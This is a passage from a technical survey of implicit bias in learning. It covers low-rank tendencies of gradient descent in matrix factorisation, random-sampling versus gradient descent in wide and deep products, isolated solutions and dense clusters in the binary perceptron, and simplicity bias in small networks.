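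Suppose the weights start at about 10⁻⁴. By the time the leading part has grown to about 1, the other part has reached 0.018. W is the product of two factors, so its second singular value is then about 0.0003. If the weights start at 10⁻⁸ instead, that value is about 10⁻⁷, because the leading part takes longer to reach 1 and the gap between the two parts widens during that time.

W is now nearly a column times a row. In the leading direction, all the entries of this column and row have the same sign, and they keep it because the errors push any entry that nears zero back away from it. The only rank-one stationary point where the column and row have this sign pattern fits all three known entries exactly, and a rank-one matrix that fits them must have x = 2 × 3/1 = 6. The second direction is still tiny when the errors vanish, and then it stops growing too.

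When no rank-one matrix fits, training slows down near a good rank-one approximation. W then grows exponentially along the leading direction of the remaining errors, which raises its rank to two. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) reports this pattern in a 4 × 4 matrix with one missing entry. The matrix has rank three only if that entry is 1.2. When training started from small initial values, the loss fell in steps, and at successive plateaus W was close to the best approximation of rank one, then two, then three. The larger initial values almost always led to rank four.

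They also proved that, in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, a trajectory leaving such a plateau generically enters the set of weights whose rank is exactly one higher. The proof requires that the matrix of remaining errors have a single largest singular value and that no small change within the current rank can lower the loss at the plateau. The time to escape grows with the logarithm of 1/α, where α is the scale of the disturbance, so training from very small starting weights is slow.

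Training that adds ranks one at a time can still end above the lowest possible rank. Bai and colleagues give a 3 × 3 example in which the known entries are the four corners (1, 3, 3 and 9) and the centre (5). Infinitely many rank-one matrices fit these entries, but descent ends at rank two. The centre shares no row or column with the corners, so training splits into two separate problems, and each adds a rank. In their experiments, descent did find the lowest rank whenever a chain of shared rows and columns connected all the known entries, as in our 2 × 2 example. They have not proved this for connected entries in general.

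### The dispute over norm and rank

Researchers first observed the low-rank tendency in experiments and explained it differently. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, reconstructed 50 × 50 matrices of rank two from 300 measurements, far too few to determine a general matrix of that size. Gradient descent on a full-width factorisation still recovered them well when it started near zero and took small steps. The solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, even with only 25 measurements, which were too few to recover the matrix.

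They conjectured that as the starting point shrinks to zero, gradient flow always ends at a solution with the smallest nuclear norm, provided that a limit exists and fits the data. This would extend a result for diagonal networks to matrices. The nuclear norm is the ℓ1 norm of the singular values, so keeping it small favours solutions with few nonzero singular values, which means low rank.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ. W then depends on the accumulated total of the errors, not on their order. W is an exponential of that total, so as the initial W shrinks toward zero, only the directions with the largest exponent stay nonzero, which is the condition for the smallest nuclear norm. In matrix completion, measurements of two entries in the same row generally don't commute, so the proof doesn't cover the most common cases.

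Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, found a reason to doubt the conjecture by adding more factors. They extended the proof for commuting measurements to every depth, which suggested that depth would make no difference. But in experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank five and ten, products of three or four factors recovered the missing entries much better than products of two when few entries were known. Solutions at every depth came close to the smallest nuclear norm when many entries were known, but when few were known they had a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that is low when a few singular values make up most of the total.

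Depth matters because it changes how fast singular values grow. For two balanced factors, *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) gives the motion of the product as

dW/dt = −√(WWᵀ) ∇f(W) − ∇f(W) √(WᵀW)

where f is the loss as a function of W. The square roots make W move faster in directions in which it is already large. Arora and colleagues derived the general rule for N balanced factors: a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N), multiplied by the pull of the loss in its direction. If one singular value is 100 times another and the pull is equal, it grows 100 times as fast at depth two, 464 times as fast at depth three and 1,000 times as fast at depth four. Large singular values therefore pull further ahead in deeper products.

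Razin and Cohen then gave an example in which training makes every norm grow without limit. The matrix is again 2 × 2, with 1 in the two off-diagonal positions, 0 at the bottom right and an unknown x at the top left. Every matrix that fits has determinant −1. Suppose W starts with a positive determinant, which happens half the time under common random starts. Training keeps the determinant positive, so the product of the diagonal entries must exceed the product of the off-diagonal ones. As training fits the data, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0. The top-left entry must therefore go to infinity, and so must every norm of W. The smaller singular value shrinks towards zero, so W approaches rank one.

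This holds at any depth of two or more, however small the initialization. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero only for two factors that start as small multiples of the identity matrix, and showed it by experiment for other cases. The 2017 conjecture also doesn't strictly cover their example, because the conjecture assumes a finite limit. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives a counterexample that the conjecture does cover, a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization ends at a rank-one solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002, although a rank-two solution with a nuclear norm of 400 also fits.

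A similar conflict appears in classification, where the margin is the usual candidate for what training maximises. In the model studied in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026), networks often converged to low-rank solutions even though a higher-rank solution had a clearly larger normalised margin. Networks with more layers had a lower effective rank after long training.

Razin and Cohen suggest thinking of training as minimising rank instead of a norm. This summarises most of the evidence better, but for the matrix with four corners and a centre, training minimises the nuclear norm. Bai and colleagues proved that the same happens when the known entries form separate, completely filled blocks, again assuming that training converges to a limit that fits those entries. If the blocks have gaps of their own, descent may minimise neither rank nor the nuclear norm. The solution depends on the path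 training takes, and no single measure of the finished matrix describes it in every case.

### Guess and check in wide products

Low-rank solutions are atypical if we measure volume directly in the space of matrices. A 5 × 5 matrix has 25 entries, so 15 independent measurements leave a flat, ten-dimensional set of matrices that fit. The rank-one matrices in this set have zero volume. But guess and check draws the factors at random, and multiplying random factors could itself favour low rank. If so, architectural bias would explain why gradient descent succeeds.

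Alexander and colleagues proved that in wide products it does not. Their prior draws every weight independently from a distribution symmetric around zero and scales the weights so that the entries of W keep a constant size as the width grows. A draw counts as fitting when its training loss is below a fixed threshold ε_train. Because every good fit already agrees with W* on combinations of the training measurements, they define the generalisation loss as the mean squared error on measurements at right angles to all of those. Their theorem concerns the difference

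P(L_gen < ε_gen | L_train < ε_train) − P(L_gen < ε_gen)

which is the probability of generalising well for a draw that fits the data, minus the same probability for a draw that ignores them. The difference goes to zero as the width k goes to infinity. For Gaussian weights, those drawn from a bell curve, it is at most of order 1/√k.

The proof uses the central limit theorem. In a product of two factors, each entry of W is a sum of k random terms. When k is large, the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, and the same holds for deeper products when every layer is wide. If a matrix has independent bell-curve entries of equal variance, measurements at right angles to each other are statistically independent, so rejecting the draws that fail on the training measurements does not change the distribution of the test measurements. The argument also covers networks that apply an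 antisymmetric function between the factors, such as tanh, whose output changes sign when its input does.

The gap is wide in the 2 × 2 example with entries 1, 2 and 3. In the limit of infinite width, with standard Gaussian weights under this scaling, each entry of W has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71, and the unknown entry has this distribution whatever the other three are. The chance that it exceeds 6 is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

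For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues cite a 2023 theorem by Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie. It covers linear products of two factors whose measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property. Such measurements roughly preserve the length of every low-rank matrix, so any low-rank error shows up in them. If gradient descent takes small steps from a very small random start, it reaches a low generalisation loss with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe that the two theorems together give the first formal proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

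However, the two procedures draw their weights from different distributions. Both theorems scale the weights to the size of each layer. Before that scaling, the guess-and-check theorem keeps the variance fixed as the width k grows, whereas the gradient descent theorem requires a variance of at most order k^(−27/2), or about 10⁻²⁷ at width 100, ignoring constants.

This difference matters because a prior concentrated tightly around zero gives a different result. If we hold the width fixed and shrink the variance, almost all the draws that fit have nearly the smallest weights that can fit. For a product of two factors, these weights give W the smallest nuclear norm. Guess and check would then put the unknown entry near 1, although it would need an impractical number of draws to find a fit. So the theorem shows that random solutions fail under a standard prior in a wide enough product, but it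 does not cover the case where the variance before scaling also shrinks as the width grows.

### Guess and check in deep products

Depth has the opposite effect. In their second theorem, Alexander and colleagues fix the width and let the depth d grow. They assume a linear product, a target W* of rank one and length 1, and measurements that satisfy the restricted isometry property. They again draw the weights from a Gaussian prior, but then rescale them so that the product has length 1. Among draws with a training loss below ε_train, at most a fraction of order 1/d have a generalisation loss of c × ε_train or more. The constant c depends only on how well the measurements preserve length, so a close fit almost guarantees good generalisation once the product is deep enough.

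This works because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one even before any data is used. Each random factor stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. For 2 × 2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller one roughly doubles with each additional factor. Alexander and colleagues use known bounds of this kind to show that the product of the middle factors is close to rank one except with a probability that falls exponentially in d. For the whole product, which includes the first and last factors, the bound on that probability weakens to 1/d.

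If a draw is close to rank one and fits the measurements, its difference from W* is close to a matrix of rank at most two. The restricted isometry property implies that a large difference of this kind would raise the training loss, so the draw must be close to W*. A draw that fits can therefore be far from W* only if it is far from rank one, and draws far from rank one become rare as depth increases. The chance of a fit doesn't shrink to zero as depth increases, because a random rank-one matrix points in the direction of W* about equally often at every depth.

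The two theorems are compatible because the singular values separate slowly when the matrices are wide. For large k, the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest singular values of a product of k × k Gaussian matrices grows by only about 1/(2k) with each added matrix. At width 100, it takes about 200 matrices to multiply the ratio by e. Rank-one matrices are therefore typical among random products that are much deeper than they are wide, but atypical among those that are much wider than they are deep. Both kinds of product can express exactly the same matrices, so this difference comes entirely from the parameter-function map.

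### The experiment and its limits

Alexander and colleagues tested both predictions on 5 × 5 matrices, with a rank-one target of length 1 and 15 random measurements. They ran eight trials for each combination of settings and reported the median generalisation loss. In each trial they drew 100 million sets of weights for the width experiments and a billion for the depth experiments, then averaged the loss over the draws that fitted.

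With two factors, guess and check got worse as the width increased, until it did no better than a single random draw that ignored the data. Gradient descent generalised well at every width. When the width was fixed at five and the depth increased to ten, guess and check improved and its performance approached that of gradient descent. The same trends appeared with tanh between the factors and with leaky ReLU, which the theorems do not cover. Gradient descent did somewhat less well with leaky ReLU in the width experiments, however. Ordinary ReLU set so many entries to zero that guess and check would have needed too many draws.

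For the widest products, each entry of W has variance 1/5, so "no better than chance" means an expected generalisation loss of about 0.24 for a random draw. Predicting zero for every test measurement would give a loss of about 0.04. A typical solution is therefore worse than predicting zero, as in the linear model with 1,000 weights.

The width experiments used a loose standard for fitting the data, though. The training loss threshold was 0.02, and the zero matrix has an expected training loss of about 0.04, so a random draw counted as fitting if it roughly halved that loss. The depth experiments used a much stricter threshold of 0.0035. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the width theorem, which holds for a threshold chosen in advance. The theorem does not rule out that, at any given width, guess and check would generalise well with a small enough threshold. They prove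 a version without a preset threshold, but only under strong extra assumptions.

They also repeated the experiments with a rank-two target and 22 measurements. Guess and check followed the same trends, but gradient descent generalised less well in the deeper products, where it found matrices with a lower effective rank than the target. The measurements were too few to rule these matrices out, so a preference for low rank could overshoot.

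The theorems contain unspecified constants, so they give no numerical guarantee for a network of a particular width or depth. Alexander and colleagues could draw on only one formal guarantee for gradient descent with finite steps and a conventional random start, and it covers linear products of two factors. The amount of training data may also matter. Pakman and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, the advantage of SGD over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

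The two theorems also use different priors, since only the depth theorem rescales each draw to length 1. They therefore can't be combined into one result about width and depth growing together. The rescaling doesn't seem to be why depth helps, because guess and check also improved with depth in an experiment without it.

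## The binary perceptron: almost all solutions are isolated, and algorithms find the others

In wide matrix products, random solutions differ in rank from the ones gradient descent finds. In the binary perceptron, random solutions and the ones algorithms find differ in how many other solutions are nearby.

A perceptron is a linear classifier. In the binary version, each of the n weights must be +1 or −1, so there are 2^n weight settings, and ordinary gradient descent cannot take small steps between them. Different settings compute different functions, so "solution" can again mean either the weight setting or the function it computes. A "typical" solution here is the kind usually found by picking uniformly at random from all the solutions.

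The training set has m = αn examples with random inputs and random labels, and α is the constraint density. As before, we reverse the sign of every input whose correct answer is no. The weights w are then a solution if every example x_a meets the constraint

x_a·w ≥ κ√n

Since w always has length √n, κ is the required margin, and at κ = 0 the answers only have to be correct. The asymmetric version of the problem uses these constraints. The symmetric version, which is easier to analyse, uses |x_a·w| ≤ κ√n instead.

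Solutions exist only up to a certain density of constraints, α, called the capacity. At zero margin, a fixed w meets a random constraint with probability 1/2, so the average number of solutions is 2^n × 2^(−αn), which stays above 1 until α = 1. The true capacity is lower because a few training sets have a huge number of solutions and pull up the average. Krauth and Mézard predicted a capacity of about 0.833 in 1989, using methods from statistical physics. Proving it took more than three decades and eventually needed computer assistance. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, give the value as 0.8330786. In the symmetric version, the average gives the correct capacity. For κ = 1, a constraint holds with probability 0.683, so the capacity is about 1.82.

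### A small example

Take five weights and three training examples, all with the correct answer yes:

- (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1)
- (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1)
- (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1)

Of the 32 weight settings, seven give all three examples a positive score.

| Weights | Scores on the three examples | Single flips that give another solution |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + + | 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |
| + + − − − | 3, 3, 3 | 5 of 5 |
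| The five settings one flip away from + + − − − | Lowest score 1 | 1 of 5 each |

Flipping one weight changes every score by 2. A score of 3 stays positive after any flip, so all five neighbours of the setting in the second row are solutions too. In the first row, every flip lowers at least one score from 1 to −1, so that solution is isolated. The nearest other solution differs from it in two weights. The number of weights in which two settings differ is their Hamming distance.

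Six of the seven solutions here form a connected cluster, and only one is isolated. In large perceptrons the proportions are reversed.

### Why nearly every solution is isolated

In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Gong and Li (October 2026) proved that almost all solutions of the asymmetric perceptron are isolated. For every density α > 0 and every margin, there are positive constants δ and c such that, for large n, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√n), all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within Hamming distance δn. This property is called strong freezing. Moving from a typical solution to another one requires changing at least a fraction δ of the weights at once.

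A rough calculation explains the √n. Each score is a sum of n terms of order one, so the scores spread over a range of order √n. Of the αn constraints, order √n have scores within a few units of the limit. Flipping one weight changes every score by an amount of order one and breaks each of these constraints with a fixed probability. The chance that none of them breaks is therefore about e^(−c√n).

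For example, let n be 10,000 and the number of examples 5,000, with zero margin. If the scores follow the positive half of a bell curve with standard deviation 100, flipping one weight breaks about 32 constraints on average, and the probability that it breaks none is about 10⁻¹⁴. The chance that any of the 10,000 possible flips gives another solution is therefore about 10⁻¹⁰.

Flipping k weights moves the scores by about √k, so the chance that every example stays correctly classified falls to about e^(−c√(nk)). The number of ways to choose k weights grows with k, but too slowly to compensate as long as k is a small fraction of n. Almost all solutions therefore have no other solution within distance δn.

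Turning this into a proof was harder, because the quantity of interest is a fraction whose denominator is the total number of solutions, which is hard to control in the asymmetric version. Gong and Li drew the number of constraints from a Poisson distribution, which makes the numbers of constraints of different kinds independent. If w is a solution, any further constraint can only remove other solutions, which makes a nearby w′ less likely to survive and the total smaller. These changes have opposite effects on the fraction, and an inequality for such cases lets Gong and Li bound the two separately, without knowing how the total fluctuates.

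The first proofs were for the symmetric version. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, proved that its typical solutions are isolated at a distance proportional to n, under an assumption about the critical points of one explicit function. Abbe, Li and Sly proved the same that year by a different method. Both proofs compare the random problem with a "planted" one, made by choosing a solution first and then drawing examples to fit it. In the asymmetric version, the two problems differ too much for that comparison to work.

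### Algorithms that succeed anyway

An isolated solution should be hard to find. Weights close to it in Hamming distance still break some constraints, so an algorithm can't first reach a nearby solution and then improve on it. In several other random problems, such as colouring the nodes of a random graph, researchers believe that efficient algorithms fail at about the density where the solutions break up into separate clusters. In the binary perceptron, the solutions are broken up this way at every positive density, so one might expect efficient algorithms to always fail.

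*Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four heuristic algorithms that solve the random-label problem up to densities between about 0.69 and 0.75, with running times that grow almost in proportion to input size. Two of them use only simple local updates, one example at a time.

Guarantees have been proved only at lower densities. Kim and Roche's majority algorithm of 1998 works below 0.005, Li, Schramm and Zhou raised the figure to 0.1, and Jo and Lee raised it to 0.327 with an online algorithm. An online algorithm sets the weights one at a time. For each weight, it sees the numbers that the weight multiplies in all the examples, and it must fix the weight's sign before it sees the numbers for the next weight. Each sign can push the scores in a chosen direction by only a limited total amount,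 so the more examples there are, the less each score gains. Jo and Lee used this limit to derive an exact threshold for online algorithms, which they located between 0.327 and 0.367 at zero margin.

### Local entropy and rare dense clusters

Baldassi and colleagues started from solutions that the heuristics return and flipped single weights at random, keeping only flips that led to another solution. These walks travelled a distance of order n, which would be impossible from a typical solution. The number of solutions around the starting point also grew exponentially with n.

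They then looked for such solutions theoretically. If N(w, d) is the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights, the local entropy of w is

S(w, d) = (1/n) ln N(w, d)

S would reach its ceiling if every weight setting were a solution. For large n, that ceiling is −d ln d − (1 − d) ln(1 − d). With 10,000 weights, about 10^242 settings lie at distance 100 from any given one. None of the settings at small distances from a typical solution is a solution, while in a dense region a large share can be.

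A uniform count almost never reveals dense regions, so Baldassi and colleagues weighted each solution by N(w, d)^y. At y = 0 all solutions count equally, and as y increases, crowded solutions count for more. In the small example, with d set to a single flip, the crowded solution in the second row of the table has five neighbours, each of those five has one, and the isolated solution has none. The crowded solution's share of the total weight is therefore 1/7 at y = 0, 1/2 at y = 1 and 5/6 at y = 2.

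For large perceptrons, they calculated the result with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is often right but lacks a general proof. At every density below the capacity, they found solutions whose local entropy at small distances is positive and close to the ceiling. These solutions form dense clusters, which contain exponentially many solutions but make up an exponentially small share of the total. They proposed that efficient algorithms succeed by finding these clusters.

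Baldassi and colleagues also tested whether crowding makes a solution easier to find. Simulated annealing, a standard search method that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer harmful ones, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of this problem. A similar random search that maximized an estimate of the local entropy, instead of minimizing the number of errors, found solutions in almost linear time up to a density of at least 0.65.

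In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023), Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues found that solutions with a margin, meaning those that satisfy the constraints with room to spare, have exponentially many other solutions a short distance away. In their calculations, the solutions with the widest margin had the highest local entropy at short distances. In the small example, too, the crowded solution has a wider margin than the isolated one, with a lowest score of 3 compared with 1.

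Even if many solutions lie at some distance from a given one, there may be no path to them. Barbier (2024), in *How to escape atypical regions in the symmetric binary perceptron*, argues that a solution with an ordinary share of scores right at the limit has no close neighbours, even if it has many solutions farther away. He therefore studied chains of solutions in which each differs only slightly from the one before. His calculations and simulations indicate that some chains eventually reach solutions that bear no resemblance to the starting point, and that the scores along these chains are distributed differently from those of typical solutions.

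### A connected cluster, and majority votes that reach it

The physics calculations left open whether such clusters exist in the strict sense, where a path of single flips through solutions connects any two members. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved that they do at low densities. In the symmetric version, for every κ there is a density below which, with high probability, some cluster has diameter n, meaning that it contains two solutions that disagree on every weight. In the asymmetric version, for every ε some cluster has diameter at least (1 − ε)n once the density is low enough.

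They also proved that an algorithm finds a solution in such a cluster in time of order n². For the asymmetric version, with inputs of +1 and −1, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Set most of the weights arbitrarily.
2. Set each weight in the next block to the sign that raises more scores than it lowers.
3. Pick out the examples with the lowest scores, and set another block of weights by the same majority rule among these examples only.
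4. Repeat with ever smaller groups of examples until all the weights are set.

The sizes of the blocks explain why this works. With m examples, a majority vote raises each score by about √(2/(πm)) per weight on average. With 100 million weights and 10,000 examples, the arbitrary weights leave scores spread over about ±10,000. Each weight in the next block raises a score by only about 0.008 on average, but the block contains 12.5 million weights, an eighth of the total, so together they raise it by about 100,000. This puts nearly every score well above zero. In larger problems, a few examples start so low that they still fall short. If 100 remain, a vote among them raises their scores by about 0.08 per weight, so only 250,000 weights are needed to raise them by another 20,000. These late weights are effectively random for the other examples and shift their scores by around 500, which is small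 compared with the 100,000 they gained earlier.

To show that the result lies in a wide cluster, Abbe and colleagues flip one of the arbitrary weights and rerun the remaining steps to get a second solution. They arrange such runs in a tree and fill the gaps between branches with intermediate solutions. At low density nearly all of the weights are arbitrary, so changing them one after another reaches solutions almost as far apart as the space allows. The symmetric version needs a different vote that pushes each score toward zero without overshooting.

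These theorems require a low density, but a weaker result holds up to the capacity. For the symmetric version, Abbe and colleagues proved that if κ is relaxed slightly, almost all solutions to the original, stricter problem lie in clusters with diameter proportional to n. Clusters of that size therefore exist at every density where solutions exist. For the asymmetric version, the same conclusion depends on an assumption about how the capacity varies with the margin.

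Abbe and colleagues showed that the wide cluster is rare in the symmetric version, but at the time they could not show this for the asymmetric version. Gong and Li's theorem now implies that it is rare there too, because every solution in a cluster of two or more has a close neighbour and so is not isolated.

### Can an algorithm find an isolated solution?

A direct argument shows that Jo and Lee's algorithm finds atypical solutions, which the existence of rare clusters alone does not prove. Jo and Lee proved that at densities below the threshold, their algorithm gives every example a score of at least (κ + ρ)√n for some fixed ρ > 0. Each score therefore exceeds the required κ√n by at least ρ√n. Flipping one weight changes the scores by only a few units, so for large n, flipping any one of the n weights gives another solution. Gong and Li's theorem implies that a solution with this property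 is atypical.

Another algorithm might leave no spare room, so researchers have tried to show that whole classes of algorithms cannot reliably find isolated solutions. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied stable algorithms, meaning those whose output changes in only a vanishing fraction of the weights when the training inputs change very slightly. They proved that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. After the inputs change, the number of solutions near the old isolated one cannot reliably be exactly one, so an algorithm whose output has to stay nearby will sometimes fail to find an isolated solution. This bound is loose, but they also proved that if a stable algorithm finds some solution with probability close to 1, the probability that this solution is isolated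 is close to 0. This second result applies to Kim and Roche's algorithm, which is stable.

Li and Schoenbach (2026) proved in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* that the probability of an online algorithm finding an isolated solution tends to zero at every density. Suppose the algorithm has only the last few signs left to choose. Any two completions differ in only a few weights, so if both are solutions, neither is isolated. At most one completion can therefore be an isolated solution, and to reach it the algorithm must choose each remaining sign correctly without seeing the data for later weights. The theorem holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computing time at each step, so the obstacle is missing information.

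Neither theorem covers every efficient algorithm, and isolated solutions alone do not prove that a problem is hard. In random XORSAT, a problem made of linear equations in binary variables, solutions can be just as frozen, yet Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving such equations, finds them quickly.

Guess and check would almost always return an isolated solution, because if each weight is an independent coin toss, the draws that fit the data are a uniform sample of the solutions. At zero margin this takes at least about 2^(αn) draws. With 1,000 weights and a density of 0.3, that is about 10^90 draws, whereas Jo and Lee's algorithm needs a number of arithmetic operations proportional to the size of the training set. The posterior and the algorithm's output therefore put nearly all their probability on different solutions, and the difference comes from which solutions the algorithm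 can reach.

### Where the algorithms stop

Abbe and colleagues ask whether efficient algorithms fail at exactly the density where the wide cluster disappears. At zero margin, the known values are these:

| Density | What happens there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.327 | Jo and Lee's algorithm works below this | Computer-assisted proof |
| 0.367 | No online algorithm works reliably above this | Computer-assisted proof |
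| 0.69 to 0.75 | The four heuristics reach their limits | Experiments |
| About 0.77 | The dense clusters appear to break up | Replica calculation |
| 0.833 | Solutions cease to exist | Computer-assisted proof |

The value of 0.77 comes from the shape of the local entropy. At lower densities, the number of solutions keeps growing with distance from a dense core, out to the distance at which typical solutions lie. Above about 0.77, the calculation no longer gives such a curve. Baldassi and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the large connected structure breaks there into separate pieces that are hard to find. Their 2023 study reports that no known algorithm works above this density, and that one designed to seek out dense regions fails at almost exactly this density. This makes a link between the breakup and the algorithms' failure plausible, but the experiments used 1,000 weights, and a better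 algorithm could still disprove it.

*On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) compares the prediction with theorems for the symmetric version at very low density α. It finds that the local entropy around the solutions with the strictest margin keeps growing with distance when κ is above about 1.43 × √(α/ln(1/α)). The proof of its local entropy formula depends on one unproved assumption, and the paper locates the threshold numerically. Earlier work by Gamarnik and colleagues rules out a wide class of efficient algorithms when κ is below a constant times the same expression, but the best algorithm with a guarantee needs κ to be at least a constant times √α. These two bounds differ by a factor of √(ln(1/α)), and no one knows whether an efficient algorithm exists between them.

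Part of the difficulty is defining a dense cluster. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) defines it as a densely branching tree of solutions and links it to the success of Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes at most in proportion to a change in the data. Li and Schoenbach expect the best algorithm of this kind to work at higher densities than Jo and Lee's, but no one has yet calculated its threshold for the binary perceptron.

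### Random labels and labels from a teacher

All these results use random labels, which no solution can predict on fresh examples, so better generalisation cannot be the reason the algorithms favour dense clusters. The binary perceptron shows that a search can pick out extremely rare solutions just because they are easier to reach.

Testing whether the easily reached solutions also generalise requires labels that follow a pattern. In 2015 Baldassi and colleagues studied a version in which a second binary perceptron, the teacher, supplies the labels. The error rate of a solution w on fresh examples is arccos(w·w_T/n)/π, where w_T is the teacher's weight vector. A solution that agrees with the teacher on 90% of the weights has an error rate of about 20%.

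Typical solutions are isolated here too, and so is the teacher. In the replica calculations, solutions in dense regions had a lower error rate than typical ones, and solutions found by one of the heuristics closely matched the predicted values. The solutions that algorithms could find were therefore also the better ones in this setting, though the evidence is from replica calculations and simulations, not a proof.

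### More than two values, and continuous weights

The same seems to be true when weights can take a few more values. In the replica calculations of *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016), most solutions are again isolated, but there are also rare dense regions that simple algorithms reach.

Most practical networks have continuous weights, which behave differently. Baldassi and colleagues (2023) compared the binary perceptron with one whose weights can take any real values, provided the weight vector has a fixed length. When the margin κ is zero or positive, the continuous model's solutions form a single connected region. To get a harder problem, they used negative margins, which let an example lie a limited distance on the wrong side of the boundary.

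For continuous weights, the local entropy measures the volume of solutions at a given distance instead of their number. The study found that even typical solutions weren't isolated, since each had a nonzero volume of other solutions around it at every distance. Rare solutions had a much larger volume of solutions around them, and their region also seemed to break up at a certain density. But SGD still found solutions beyond that density, apparently almost up to the capacity.

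In the continuous model, an algorithm does not need the rare wide regions to succeed, although in the experiments the usual algorithms tended to end up in them when they existed. Baldassi and colleagues expect the difference between discrete and continuous weights to be smaller in deep networks, but their calculations cover only a single layer.

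## Small networks on binary inputs: functions that are rare in a list and common among random weights

In the binary perceptron, different weight settings compute different functions, so random weights favour none of them. In networks with hidden layers, random weights favour some functions over others. For networks with seven binary inputs, a computer can measure this bias by writing out the 128-row truth table of each random network and counting how often each table occurs.

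### Sampling ten billion networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single output. They drew the weights from normal and uniform distributions of several widths, taking 10 billion draws from one distribution and 10 million from each of the others. The choice of distribution made very little difference.

If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly give 10 billion different functions. The chance of even one repeat would be about 10⁻¹⁹. In fact some functions came up again and again. Ranked by frequency, the function in position r had a probability close to

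P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This formula has no adjustable constants. It puts the most common function at about 1.1% of all draws and the thousandth most common at about 1 in 89,000. A sample of 10 billion draws is too small to measure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, so the measurements cover only about eight of the 39 orders of magnitude mentioned in the first section. The rest is extrapolated by assuming that the formula holds for the whole list.

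To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and applied a version of Lempel-Ziv compression. It cuts the string into words from left to right, and each new word is the shortest piece that does not already occur earlier. Strings with a repeating pattern need few words. The complexity is

K = log₂(128) × (words read forwards + words read backwards) / 2

except that the two constant functions get K = 7. The function that copies the last input, for example, gives the string 0101…01. This splits into 0, 1 and all the rest, which makes three words in either direction, so K = 21.

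In a sample of 100 million draws, every function with a high frequency had a low K. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave the same pattern. It fits an upper bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The reason is that a common function always has a short description. If f has probability P, at most 1/P functions can be as likely as f, so writing down its position in the ranking takes about log₂(1/P) bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could in principle reconstruct the ranking and look f up. A function with no short description therefore cannot be common. The converse fails, since a simple function can still be rare. The argument also concerns the shortest possible description, which no program can compute in general, and Lempel-Ziv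 compression is only a stand-in for it.

### Networks without a preference for simple functions

The strength of this preference depends on the architecture and the size of the weights. In their seven-input study, Mingard and colleagues varied the weight size in networks with ten layers of tanh units. With small weights, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. Large weights make the network chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow until the outputs are nearly unrelated.

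In the chaotic regime a simple function was still more likely than a complex one, but most draws nevertheless gave complex functions, because there are so many of them. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), together they have

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

When a is below 1, this total grows with K, and the many complex functions outweigh the few simple ones. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary of the study, moving towards chaos weakens the preference for simplicity and harms generalisation.

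A strong preference for simple functions can also hurt generalisation. Four binary inputs allow only 2^16 = 65,536 functions, few enough for Mingard and colleagues to measure the probabilities of even some unlikely ones. The ordered network produced some functions with a probability far below 1 in 65,536, which is what each would have if all were equally likely. If the target is one of these functions, the network should generalise worse than random guessing.

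In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared a wider range of architectures. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points in the plane and measured the complexity of the resulting pictures. One measure was average frequency, which is low for smooth pictures and high for finely varying ones. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed smooth functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with both.

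Part of the difference between ReLU and tanh networks comes from how their units respond to larger weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and added constant by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing the function's shape. A tanh unit's output always stays between -1 and 1, so larger weights turn its gentle slope into a sharp step, and stacking layers of these steps produces a jagged function.

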